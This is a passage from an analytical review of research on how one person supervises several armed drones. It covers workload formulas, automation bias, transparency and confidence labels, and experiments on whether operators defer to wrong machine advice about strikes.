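The formula's denominator includes waiting, which doesn't take up the operator's time, so the formula makes more sense as a limit on lateness than on workload. Each UAV now goes through a 210-second cycle and spends 60 of those seconds below standard, either waiting or getting help. With 3.5 such UAVs, an average of one would be below standard at any moment, and the operator would be busy only half the time. The operator could physically handle more UAVs, but on average more than one would then need help at any moment.

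Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, since a single UAV never has to queue behind another. Cummings and Mitchell measured waits with four UAVs, so their result is a reasonable check on whether four was too many. It is less useful for predicting what would happen with eight UAVs, when waits would probably be longer.

### How far the estimates fell

Cummings and Mitchell estimated how many UAVs one operator could control in MAUVE's heavy-replanning sessions, using one formula that included waiting time and one that did not. Including waiting time lowered the estimate by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of decision support. Operators with the active level of support, whose scheduling aid distracted them, were not effectively controlling even their four UAVs.

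Under management by exception, the estimate fell by 36%. Automatic arming and firing should have reduced both queues and interaction time, but operators still overlooked UAVs that had other problems. In the worked example, an average wait of 23 seconds would lower the fan-out by the same 36%, from 6 to 3.8, and a wait of about two minutes would lower it by 67%. Short waits therefore have a disproportionate effect in this formula, since the first 23 seconds remove 2.2 vehicles and the next 100 remove only 1.9.

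The percentages are based on three operators at each level, so the differences between levels are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not as an accurate prediction. They also warn that the estimates depend on the task, since a change in replanning alone dramatically affected waiting times.

The formula covers vehicles that are alike and work independently. A mixed force could require the operator to switch between different kinds of problem, which takes extra time even when the vehicles need the same total attention. The operator has to stop thinking about one problem and remember the details of the next before acting on it. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate this reorientation from the rest of the interaction time, because their software recorded which UAV an operator was working on but not when the operator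 had understood its problem.

### Why capacity is not accuracy

The formula does not include whether the operator's decisions are right. If the operator in the example starts approving every request after a glance, and interaction time falls from 30 to 15 seconds, the fan-out rises from 6 to 11, ignoring waits. The estimate of how many vehicles the operator can "effectively control" therefore rises even though the operator may be approving every wrong strike.

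Under exception, a UAV can fire without the operator doing anything, so the time before the strike counts as neglect time and automating the strike raises the fan-out estimate. But the purpose of a veto is for someone to check the strike, which takes interaction time. Suppose the operator in the example spends 20 of the 150 seconds of neglect time reading a strike announcement and looking at the target. Interaction time is then 50 seconds and neglect time 130, and the fan-out without waits is 3.6. An operator who reads the announcements can therefore supervise only three UAVs, rather than the six possible when ignoring them.

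The published estimate for management by exception probably leaves out much of this checking. Cummings and Mitchell measured interaction time from when an operator selected a UAV in difficulty to when the operator sent it a solution. A veto operator who read an exception box, decided that the strike was right and let it go ahead sent nothing, so the formula didn't count that work. Yet these operators were still responsible for deciding whether each arming and firing was appropriate. If they checked each one carefully, the 36% reduction is too small. If they didn't, the estimate describes how many UAVs a person can run without supervising their strikes.

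*Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a later version of the capacity model that uses operators' eye fixations to predict, in real time, when they will fail to prevent a UAV from being damaged in a hazard area. Warning operators at those moments halved the damage rate compared with no warnings. A similar system could alert operators to a strike countdown they hadn't looked at, which would address some of the delay that grows with the number of vehicles, but it wouldn't help an operator who had looked at the target and misjudged it.

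### Larger teams and swarms

The number of vehicles is a poor measure of load when the vehicles need different amounts of attention. Suppose each strike decision takes the operator 20 seconds. Four UAVs that each need a decision every two minutes keep the operator busy 67% of the time, while forty UAVs that each need one every hour take up only 22%. The operator with four UAVs is also much more likely to have two countdowns running at once.

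Operators supervising the same number of vehicles can have very different jobs. Cummings and Mitchell gave each participant four UAVs, as did Rebensky and colleagues. In Cummings and Mitchell's MAUVE experiment, the UAVs had 19 targets in 30 minutes, or about 0.6 a minute. Rebensky's UAVs labelled about 24 targets in five minutes, or about 4.8 a minute. Rebensky's participants weren't necessarily eight times as busy, because checking a label may take less time than managing a strike.

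*Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, a US defence intelligence report that draws on air traffic control and remote piloting, puts the number of craft one person can control at 16 for simple tasks, but stresses that the maximum depends heavily on how complex the piloting and the mission are. That figure is not a safe guide to how many armed UAVs one person could supervise if each proposed strikes on ambiguous targets.

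Mobility Engineering Tech's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports results from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Over four years, researchers deployed swarms of up to 250 autonomous aerial drones and ground rovers at military urban training sites. They used real vehicles, which is a clear advantage over a desktop simulator, and buildings interfered with the vehicles' communications as they would in a city.

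But the swarms' job was to gather information, according to Mobility Engineering Tech. If a drone photographs the wrong building, the swarm can send another. The figure of 100 therefore doesn't show that one person could check strikes by 100 vehicles, under either consent or timed veto. Adams, one of the researchers, described the work as a first step towards the data needed for such a system, not a final solution.

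One response to overload is to add operators, but they then have to coordinate. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) reports a desktop simulation of how this coordination makes operating several remotely piloted aircraft more complex. Coordination could be a particular problem with timed veto. If two people share eight UAVs and hand them back and forth, a message cancelling a target has to reach whoever is responsible for that UAV before the countdown ends. Each person might also assume that the other will veto the strike.

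Another experiment, *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness*, examines a pilot's awareness as the number of UAVs increases. The pilot sits in a simulated single-seat attack helicopter and assigns the UAVs tasks that include reconnaissance and attack. During the mission, the researchers ask where particular vehicles are and measure how long the pilot takes to look at the right place. This tests awareness better than asking people how aware they felt, and because the result is a time in seconds, researchers can compare it directly with the length of a countdown. But a pilot who knows where a UAV is may not know whether its target is right. To find out whether more vehicles lead to more wrongful strikes, an experiment would also have to include wrong targets for the pilot to catch.

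## Experiments in which the automation names the wrong target

A veto helps only when the software has chosen a wrong target. To measure how well a veto works, researchers have to plant errors in the software's advice and count how many the operators correct. Reynolds's recogniser was right 80% of the time, but he didn't report how many of its errors his participants caught. Experiments that separated right advice from wrong found that operators correct most errors, but fewer when the advice is labelled high-confidence. When the software displays its reasons, operators often decide faster and accept more good advice, but in most of the experiments they did not reject more bad advice.

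### Three armed UAVs and a recogniser that was right half the time

In *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, Prabhala and Gallimore (2004) had 12 volunteers at Wright State University supervise three armed UAVs on 350-second missions. Each UAV flew past six targets, so a participant faced 18, or one every 19 seconds on average. When a target came within range, the participant used its sensor image to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy.

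Participants flew with the automation off, always on, or under their control, so they could turn it on and off as their workload changed. When it was on, the automation highlighted each target and labelled it as friend or enemy. Everyone flew all three conditions twice, once with automation meant to be right 50% of the time and once with automation meant to be right 75% of the time.

Prabhala, Gallimore and Narayanan (2003), in *Human Effectiveness Issues in Simulated Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, describe a related simulator from the same group. Its UAVs carried four types of ammunition for four types of target, and the designers named the ammunition so that operators could easily pick the right type once they had identified the target.

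These are the results at 50% reliability.

| Automation | Identified correctly | Not identified | Misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 89.7% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Always on, software right | 86.1% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| Always on, software wrong | 85.2% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| Switchable | 96% | about 1% | 2–3% |

When the software was always on, participants did almost equally well whether it was right or wrong. The reported percentages match 12 misidentified targets out of the 108 that the software had labelled correctly, and 13 out of the 108 that it had labelled wrongly. Prabhala and Gallimore suggest that participants may have trusted the always-on software too much, but if they had, they would have done much worse when it was wrong.

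A simple model gives an idea of how much trust these numbers allow. Suppose a participant copies the software's label without judging the image on a share $c$ of targets, and judges the others independently with an error rate of $q$. Then

$$\text{errors when the software is right} = (1-c)\,q,$$

$$\text{errors when the software is wrong} = c + (1-c)\,q.$$

The difference between the two error rates is $c$, the share of labels that participants copied. Here it is one target in 108, or 0.9 percentage points. If participants had copied a third of the labels, they would have made about 36 more errors when the software was wrong than when it was right. If the targets are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -8 to +9 points, so participants may have copied some labels, but probably not many.

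Something other than trust must therefore explain why misidentifications more than doubled when the automation was on. Participants left fewer targets unidentified, so the highlighting may have led them to deal with more targets but look at each one less carefully. Labels that contradicted the image may also have been distracting. Decision times would help distinguish these explanations, but Prabhala and Gallimore don't report any.

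Fifty per cent reliability is also an odd setting for testing excessive trust. With only two possible labels, software that is right half the time is about as useful as a coin toss, so participants who noticed this had good reason to ignore it. The 75% setting would be more revealing, but Prabhala and Gallimore break down the errors only for the 50% setting.

Participants identified significantly more targets correctly at 75% reliability than at 50%, but the mix of targets also changed. Each UAV encountered three friends and three enemies at 50% reliability, and two friends and four enemies at 75%. A participant who called everything an enemy would have scored 50% in the first case and 67% in the second. The software's reliability had no effect on the missions without automation, but the published figures for those missions cover only one mix, so they don't show how much the mix mattered.

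The switchable condition produced significantly better results than the other two. Prabhala and Gallimore credit participants' ability to adjust the automation to their workload. That doesn't fully explain the result, because they report 96% accuracy whether participants had the software on or off. It isn't obvious why the option to switch would make people so much better at judging an image without help. They don't report the order of the missions, so practice may have contributed.

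The misidentification rate also counts both friends mistaken for enemies (wrongful strikes) and enemies mistaken for friends (lost strikes). A 12% rate could consist almost entirely of either error.

### Advice that is usually right

Operators have better reason to rely on software that is right most of the time. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants chose which enemy unit to engage and which friendly unit should engage it. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. One version only organised the relevant information, while three others recommended which units to pair.

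Participants decided faster with correct automation than without any. Wrong automation made their decisions less accurate. At 80% overall reliability, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, while at 60%, both reduced it. Rovira and colleagues advise designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to give users information, or tools for inspecting the raw data, instead.

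Wrongful strikes can fall as the software becomes more reliable, even if operators miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals. At 60% reliability, 40 are wrong, and an operator who misses 25% of these lets 10 through. At 80% reliability, 20 are wrong, and an operator who misses 40% of these lets 8 through. The miss rate would have to double to 50% to cancel out the improvement in the software.

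Cummings found a similar weakness in an experiment on redirecting missiles in flight, discussed in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). When a new target appeared, operators had to decide which missile to send to it. Those given a single recommendation by the computer tended to accept it even when it was wrong, which Cummings interpreted as automation bias. This is more direct evidence than the wrongful strikes in MAUVE, because the computer gave bad advice, whereas MAUVE's operators may simply have missed a cancellation.

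People can accept wrong advice for reasons other than bias. Software often makes mistakes on cases that are hard for people too, and someone who carefully checks a hard case may reach the same wrong answer. To isolate the effect of the advice, an experimenter needs to know how often people get the same cases wrong without it.

### False alarms and overlooked targets

A recogniser can mark something that isn't a target (a false alarm) or miss a real target. The designer can make one error rarer but the other more common by changing how much evidence the software needs before it marks a target. Two recognisers with the same overall reliability can therefore give the operator quite different work.

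Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, distinguish reliance on an alerting system from compliance with it. Operators rely on the system when they stop watching the raw data because no alert has sounded, and they comply with it when they act on an alert. Events the system misses mainly reduce reliance, so operators watch the raw data more closely and have less attention for other tasks. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so operators respond to alerts late or ignore them. Levinthal and Wickens (2006) extended this work to operators with several UAVs in *Management of Multiple UAVs with Imperfect Automation*, which compares aids prone to misses with aids prone to false alarms.

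Ignoring a false alarm does no harm under consent, but under timed veto it lets a strike on the wrong target go ahead. If a recogniser marks too many targets, operators could therefore learn to ignore the announcements they need to veto.

When the software overlooks a target, it announces no strike, so the operator has nothing to approve or veto. The target is not struck unless the operator finds it independently. Experiments that count only responses to announcements leave out these missed strikes, although Rebensky and colleagues included two overlooked targets in each mission.

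### Displaying the software's reasons

Operators might spot the software's mistakes more easily if it showed them how it reached its recommendation, a feature researchers call transparency. A group that includes Shayne Loft, Vanessa Bowden and Monica Tatasciore at the University of Western Australia has tested transparency in a series of experiments on assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions. The experiments involve no weapons, but they include many more planted errors than most of the UAV studies.

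In each trial, the participant chooses one of two vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, which are weighted differently in each mission. Rain or other conditions along the route can change the scores. The software recommends a vehicle, and the participant either accepts it or picks the other. The software makes mistakes by leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect.

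With high transparency, bar graphs show the software's score for each vehicle, the conditions it considered, and how much each condition raised or lowered the score. If the software has overlooked rain, the rain symbol is missing from the graph. A careful participant can find the error by comparing the graph with the map.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) tested 193 people with software that was right 65% or 90% of the time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) tested 131 students with software that was right 75% of the time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) ran two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using software that was right 80% of the time. The table shows how results changed from less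 to more transparency.

| Experiment | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2024 | 88% to 94% | No significant change | 18.0 s to 13.5 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 | 86% to 91% | 72% to 73% | 11.7 s to 10.7 s |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first | 88% to 92% | No significant change | No significant change |
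| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second | Increased | No significant change | Decreased |

In the experiment in the first row, the experimenters counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged whether the software's information was accurate. Even the less transparent display showed the software's calculated scores.

The 2025 paper also pools the group's six experiments. On average, transparency increased acceptance of good advice, sped up correct decisions and lowered perceived workload, but it did not significantly improve rejection of bad advice. It also made people more inclined to agree with the software.

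If the 2024 rates for 75% reliability applied to strikes, high transparency could reduce mistaken refusals far more than wrong strikes. Suppose the software proposes 100 strikes, 10 of them wrong, and the operator answers every one. With low transparency, the operator would let through 2.8 wrong strikes and refuse 12.6 right ones. With high transparency, the operator would let through 2.7 wrong strikes and refuse 8.1 right ones. The explanation would allow 4.5 more right strikes but prevent only 0.1 wrong ones.

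The copying model offers a possible explanation. With low transparency, participants made errors on 14% of trials with good advice and 28% with bad advice. The model takes the difference, 14%, as the share of recommendations they copied. It estimates that they were wrong about 16% of the time when they judged for themselves, close to their 17% error rate in practice trials without advice. With high transparency, the estimated error rate for their own judgments fell to 11%, but the estimated share of recommendations they copied rose to 18%. For bad advice, the two changes almost cancelled out.

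The model is crude, since real people do more than copy or ignore advice. But it agrees with the researchers' own analysis, in which transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad but also more biased towards agreeing. A detailed graph can help someone check a recommendation, but it can also make the recommendation more convincing to someone who hasn't checked it.

Transparency did not slow decisions in any of these experiments, and the time it saved could be useful under timed veto. An operator who needs 13.5 seconds per decision rather than 18 can review more announcements before their countdowns end. That would reduce wrongful strikes from announcements nobody reviewed, even if the operator got no better at judging bad advice. The experiments did not test this, because participants handled one recommendation at a time and an unanswered trial counted as an error, not as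 agreement.

The saving may also disappear when operators need it most. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, tested whether transparency could offset the harm from short deadlines. Tatasciore and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that transparency does not appear to offset either time pressure or the demands of additional tasks, both of which veto operators usually face.

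### Why earlier experiments looked more promising

Experiments linked to the US Army Research Laboratory produced more favourable results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with software that recommended a main plan and a backup. They completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the main plan was wrong in three of each eight. Performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not increase.

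*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task in which participants defended a base. According to Military Embedded Systems, the laboratory's researchers concluded from the series that transparency helped people accept correct plans and reject incorrect ones. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* also cites experiments in which both kinds of decision improved.

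The kind of error may explain much of the disagreement. Mercado's software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. If the software shows its assumptions, a participant who has read the report can see which one is out of date. In the Australian experiments, the participant had to find a missing symbol or a wrong number among several correct ones, which takes more work.

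If this explanation is right, transparency should help more with cancelled targets than with misidentified ones. An announcement that displayed the order authorising the strike could remind an operator of a later message cancelling it, but showing the features that led the software to classify a blurred vehicle as hostile might only make a wrong classification more persuasive.

The experiments also differ in the number of planted errors. Each of Mercado's participants saw only three bad plans at each level of transparency, compared with 25 in the Australian experiment with 75% reliability. The Australian result is therefore more precise, but transparency wasn't harmless in every experiment. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites one by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which transparency made people worse at rejecting bad advice.

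### Displaying the software's confidence

The software can also show a confidence level with each recommendation. In the 2024 experiment with 131 students, about half saw a label of "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the labels were accurate. Of every 100 recommendations, 50 carried each label, and 5 of the "highly" confident ones and 20 of the "somewhat" confident ones were bad.

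Participants used the labels, but the labels did not improve overall performance. Participants who saw them rejected 72% of bad recommendations, compared with 73% in the group without labels. When the labels showed moderate confidence, participants rejected 74% of bad recommendations and took 12.0 seconds to make a correct decision. When the labels showed high confidence, they rejected only 64% and took 10.3 seconds, but they also accepted more good recommendations, 91% compared with 87%. Participants were more cautious about some recommendations and less cautious about others, and the two effects roughly balanced.

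The next table shows the copying model applied to these results and the earlier ones. Lin's figures are the ones already derived for weapon requests, and her error rates are slightly too high because participants left some requests unanswered.

| Advice | Share correct | Errors when advice was right | Errors when advice was wrong | Estimated copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhala and Gallimore, always on | 50% | 14% | 15% | 1% |
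| "Somewhat" confident | 60% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Low transparency | 75% | 14% | 28% | 14% |
| High transparency | 75% | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Lin, weapon requests | 80% | 20% | 43% | 23% |
| "Highly" confident | 90% | 9% | 36% | 27% |

Copying rises with reliability throughout the table. The tasks differed too much for this to be a dependable curve, although the results for the two confidence labels come from the same people doing the same task. Gegoff and colleagues found a related pattern in their 2024 experiment. With the high-transparency display, participants rejected bad advice less often when the software was 90% reliable than when it was 65% reliable, but reliability made no significant difference with the less transparent display.

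Operators can reasonably follow more accurate advice more often, since many people can't match 90% accuracy on their own. But doing so makes them less likely to catch the automation's mistakes in the remaining 10% of cases.

Confidence labels helped more in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* discusses. Pilots used a system that advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the system's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But the system's low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so a pilot could do well by always rejecting it. Some pilots reported doing this, so they also rejected the advice when it was right.

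A strike system could use such a signal without relying on the operator to interpret it, by requiring consent for low-confidence targets and allowing a timed veto only for high-confidence ones. At the rates in the 2024 experiment, four-fifths of the bad proposals would need approval. The remaining fifth would go ahead unless the operator vetoed them, and the high-confidence label makes operators less likely to object. No experiment described here has tested this arrangement, and it would depend on the software's confidence being accurate in combat.

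### Getting operators to check

In the 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let participants decide for each mission whether to see the software's reasons. Participants chose to see them on 41% of missions on average, even though this required only the effort of reading them. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never asked for the reasons. Participants were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they always or never saw the reasons.

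Participants asked for the reasons more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when an error would cost them more of their bonus. Higher stakes did not improve accuracy either. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with the same kind of bonus, participants checked more and rejected more bad advice when the stakes were higher. A bonus of a few dollars is a weak substitute for the stakes of a strike.

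In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software reminded participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate, but this did not improve their accuracy. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that how much people benefit from explanations may depend on how well they can control their attention, which could matter for selecting and training operators.

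In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues varied how much information participants received about the vehicles and whether they also received a recommended choice. Without a recommendation, participants scrutinised the information more and were better at telling whether it was accurate, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer.

Rovira's advice to provide information instead of recommendations is hard to apply under timed veto, because the announcement of a strike already reveals what the software has concluded. Under consent, a designer could withhold that conclusion until the operator had made an independent judgment, though this would slow decisions.

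## Experiments on single decisions to fire or hold back

Several recent experiments leave out the other vehicles and test only whether a person changes a decision to kill because a machine disagrees. Participants make one decision at a time, so these experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong proposal they have looked at, but not how many proposals they would get to in time. The results differ widely. Students and online volunteers usually gave in to a robot that gave random advice, while military cadets who could see the evidence usually kept their own judgment.

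### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and one with 423 American adults online. Participants played a drone operator visiting 12 destinations. Beforehand, they saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The researchers also told them that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice.

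At each destination, eight aerial photographs of buildings appeared for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which one it had. The participant answered, rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, and then answered and rated their confidence again. The robot repeated its agreement or disagreement, and the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. There was no time limit, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

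The robot did not analyse the photographs, although it had introduced itself as a fallible system that could process such images. It agreed with the participant's first answer at half of the destinations and disagreed at the other half, whether or not that answer was correct.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
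| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers correct, after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The accuracy drop of about 20 points applies only to the destinations where the robot disagreed. Over all 12 destinations, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% in the laboratory and from 65% to about 53% online.

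Participants could still tell, to some extent, when the robot was wrong. If first answers in the laboratory were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, participants abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The online figures are less consistent. Holbrook and colleagues report that online participants were also more likely to reverse wrong answers than right ones, but final accuracy should then have been at least 45%, unless first answers were unusually accurate where the robot disagreed.

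In the laboratory figures, participants' final answers matched about 66% of the robot's wrong labels and were wrong for about 9% of its correct ones. Under the copying model applied earlier to the multi-vehicle experiments, participants would have copied 57% of the robot's labels, about twice the highest estimate for those experiments.

The task helps to explain why. The photograph that reappeared contained no evidence, so participants couldn't find the answer by looking at it longer. They had only a hazy memory, and their average confidence was about 55 out of 100. Online participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Anyone who believed the robot was more capable had good reason to follow it, but that belief was mistaken. An operator who can reopen the sensor image is in a better position, unless the image is too poor to help.

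Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty because it disagreed so often. That would have been difficult in 12 trials, because even a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time on about 32% of trials. In about one in six sets of 12 trials, it would disagree six or more times by chance.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room influenced participants no more than a projection of it did. Online, participants reversed 67.9% of their answers when an animated humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box. The text box is closer to what a drone operator would see.

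Participants were more willing to call off a strike than to start one. The odds that their missile decision went against their first answer were a little over twice as high when that answer was "enemy" as when it was "civilian". Wrong advice to hold fire may therefore be more persuasive than wrong advice to shoot.

Having operators make an independent judgment before they see the software's conclusion is evidently not enough to prevent deference when they have no way to check. Holbrook and colleagues propose a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, but their participants had already committed to an answer before hearing the robot, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with.

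### Cadets who could see the evidence

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer, but the task did not include firing a weapon. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment in nine countries.

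Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These still include trials in which the person's first answer was already the same as the AI's wrong one, so they could not switch to it. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice (77%), they abandoned about one right answer in ten, compared with about half in Holbrook's laboratory.

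The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion. That figure is probably an artefact, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their decision. Someone who was right from the start and agreed with the AI apparently counted as rejecting its advice.

The paper favours training as a possible reason for the cadets' better results. But the public sample averaged only 52% in the practice rounds, little better than guessing between two options, so many participants in it may not have understood the task or tried hard. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they couldn't adjust for the three years between the surveys or for differences in motivation.

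Unlike Holbrook's experiments, Kahn and colleagues' experiment can show whether people treat a machine differently from a person. It found no significant difference in how often cadets switched after advice from the AI and after advice from the human analyst. But cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained as when it was described as still being tested.

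In an Australian experiment, officer cadets used a remotely controlled gun to protect a reconnaissance party (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). In each 20-second film clip, a stranger appeared and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. The cadet could click to shoot; otherwise, the clip ended without a shot. Some clips carried correct or incorrect text labels like those of an image-recognition system.

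The labels had no significant effect on 54 cadets who watched clear clips, so the researchers darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets and again found no significant effect. Cadets who watched the clear clips decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The second group decided correctly 69.4% of the time with correct labels and 72.2% with wrong ones. The experiment was too small to rule out an effect of 10 percentage points, but it does rule out an effect close to that of Holbrook's robot.

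The cadets shot many unarmed people, regardless of the labels. The paper reports that accuracy in the clear clips was 96.1% when the correct action was to hold fire and 68.9% when it was to shoot, and infers that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger. But half of the clips showed a weapon, so these figures imply an overall accuracy of 82.5%, and the reported figure was 77.6%. The numbers are consistent if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% the share of decisions to shoot that were correct. On that reading, cadets shot about 94% of the armed people and 42% of the unarmed ones in the clear clips, and 90% and 53% in the blurred ones.

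The paper's statistical model supports this reading. By its estimate, even in the clear clips, cadets chose correctly only 32% of the time when a person in military clothing held a camera and the label was wrong. The camera had an unusual shape, and cadets evidently took it for a weapon. They were confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. A correct label could have prevented many of these shots, but the cadets didn't use it.

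Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake, and they had some reason to, since the labels were wrong half the time. The advice in Holbrook's and Kahn's experiments was also right only about half the time. All three experiments therefore show how people treat useless advice, although the cadets could tell from the film clips that it was useless and Holbrook's participants could not. A recogniser good enough for a military to deploy would make fewer mistakes, and people in the multi-vehicle experiments followed advice more when it was more reliable.

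### Dilemmas and the feeling of responsibility

Sometimes the operator knows the target is an enemy and has to decide whether a strike is worth the harm to others. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) gave 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy a task built around that decision. A grid showed 100 groups of ten allied soldiers and at most one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies died. An attack killed the enemy but could also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby, with a probability between 10% and 50%. With 20 allies at 30% risk, for example, an attack would kill six allies on average, so fewer would die if the cadet held fire.

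In one block of trials, the cadets had only a marker showing the danger area. In another they also had a scale showing the risk, and in a third the software recommended whichever choice had the lower expected losses. The cadets attacked in 54% of the dilemmas, and the kind of help made no significant difference.

That result is a poor measure of the software's influence, because expected losses favoured attacking in seven of the 15 dilemmas, favoured holding fire in seven and were equal in one. A cadet who obeyed every recommendation would have attacked about half the time, much as the cadets did anyway. A better measure is how often cadets made the choice with the lower expected losses. Over all trials, including easy ones, they did so 94.1% of the time with the marker alone, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with recommendations. Only the difference between the risk scale and recommendations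 was significant. The software never recommended the choice with higher expected losses, so the experiment couldn't test whether cadets would resist bad advice.

The cadets' feeling of responsibility changed much more. On a scale from -100 to 100, it averaged 84 with the marker alone, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. The researchers also indirectly measured the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own action. People tend to perceive less time between an action and its effect when the action is voluntary, so the cadets estimated the delay between their key press and a tone. These estimates did not change significantly with the software's help, so there was no sign that the cadets felt less in control.

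The group continued this work with military cadets in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), which examines whether the "moral behaviour" of an AI affects the cadets' decisions about drone attacks and their sense of agency. A follow-up by Salatino, Prével and colleagues, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), cites that study as evidence that people feel less responsible when they work with an AI.

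The follow-up gave 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with and without AI advice. They attacked in 60% of the dilemmas, and the paper reports no effect of the advice or the time limit on that rate. On a 200-point scale, responsibility ratings fell slightly, from 75 to 69 with AI advice and from 73 to 71 with the shorter limit. Feeling less responsible would matter for a veto if it made operators check less carefully, but neither experiment tested this.

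*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint on a similar task, comes closer to measuring resistance to bad advice, because its AI was sometimes obviously wrong. AI assistance made military participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. Tatasciore and Loft, however, found that people caught fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25 to choose a vehicle. An obvious error takes little time to spot, which may explain the difference.

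The dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so researchers can't always tell which strikes were wrongful. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, the researchers asked five officers about 55 difficult scenarios and kept 15 in which at least one officer would attack. The officers chose to attack only 20% of the time. Someone who follows the AI in such a case may be giving in to it or may agree with it.

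Cadets' opinions of machine advice poorly predict its effect on them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, cadets faced a dilemma between minimising deaths and protecting civilians, and received advice from a robot or a human. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of the cadets moved towards the choice with fewer deaths when advised to, whether by a human or a robot. Most of those who moved changed again when they received the opposite advice.

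### When the person does not answer

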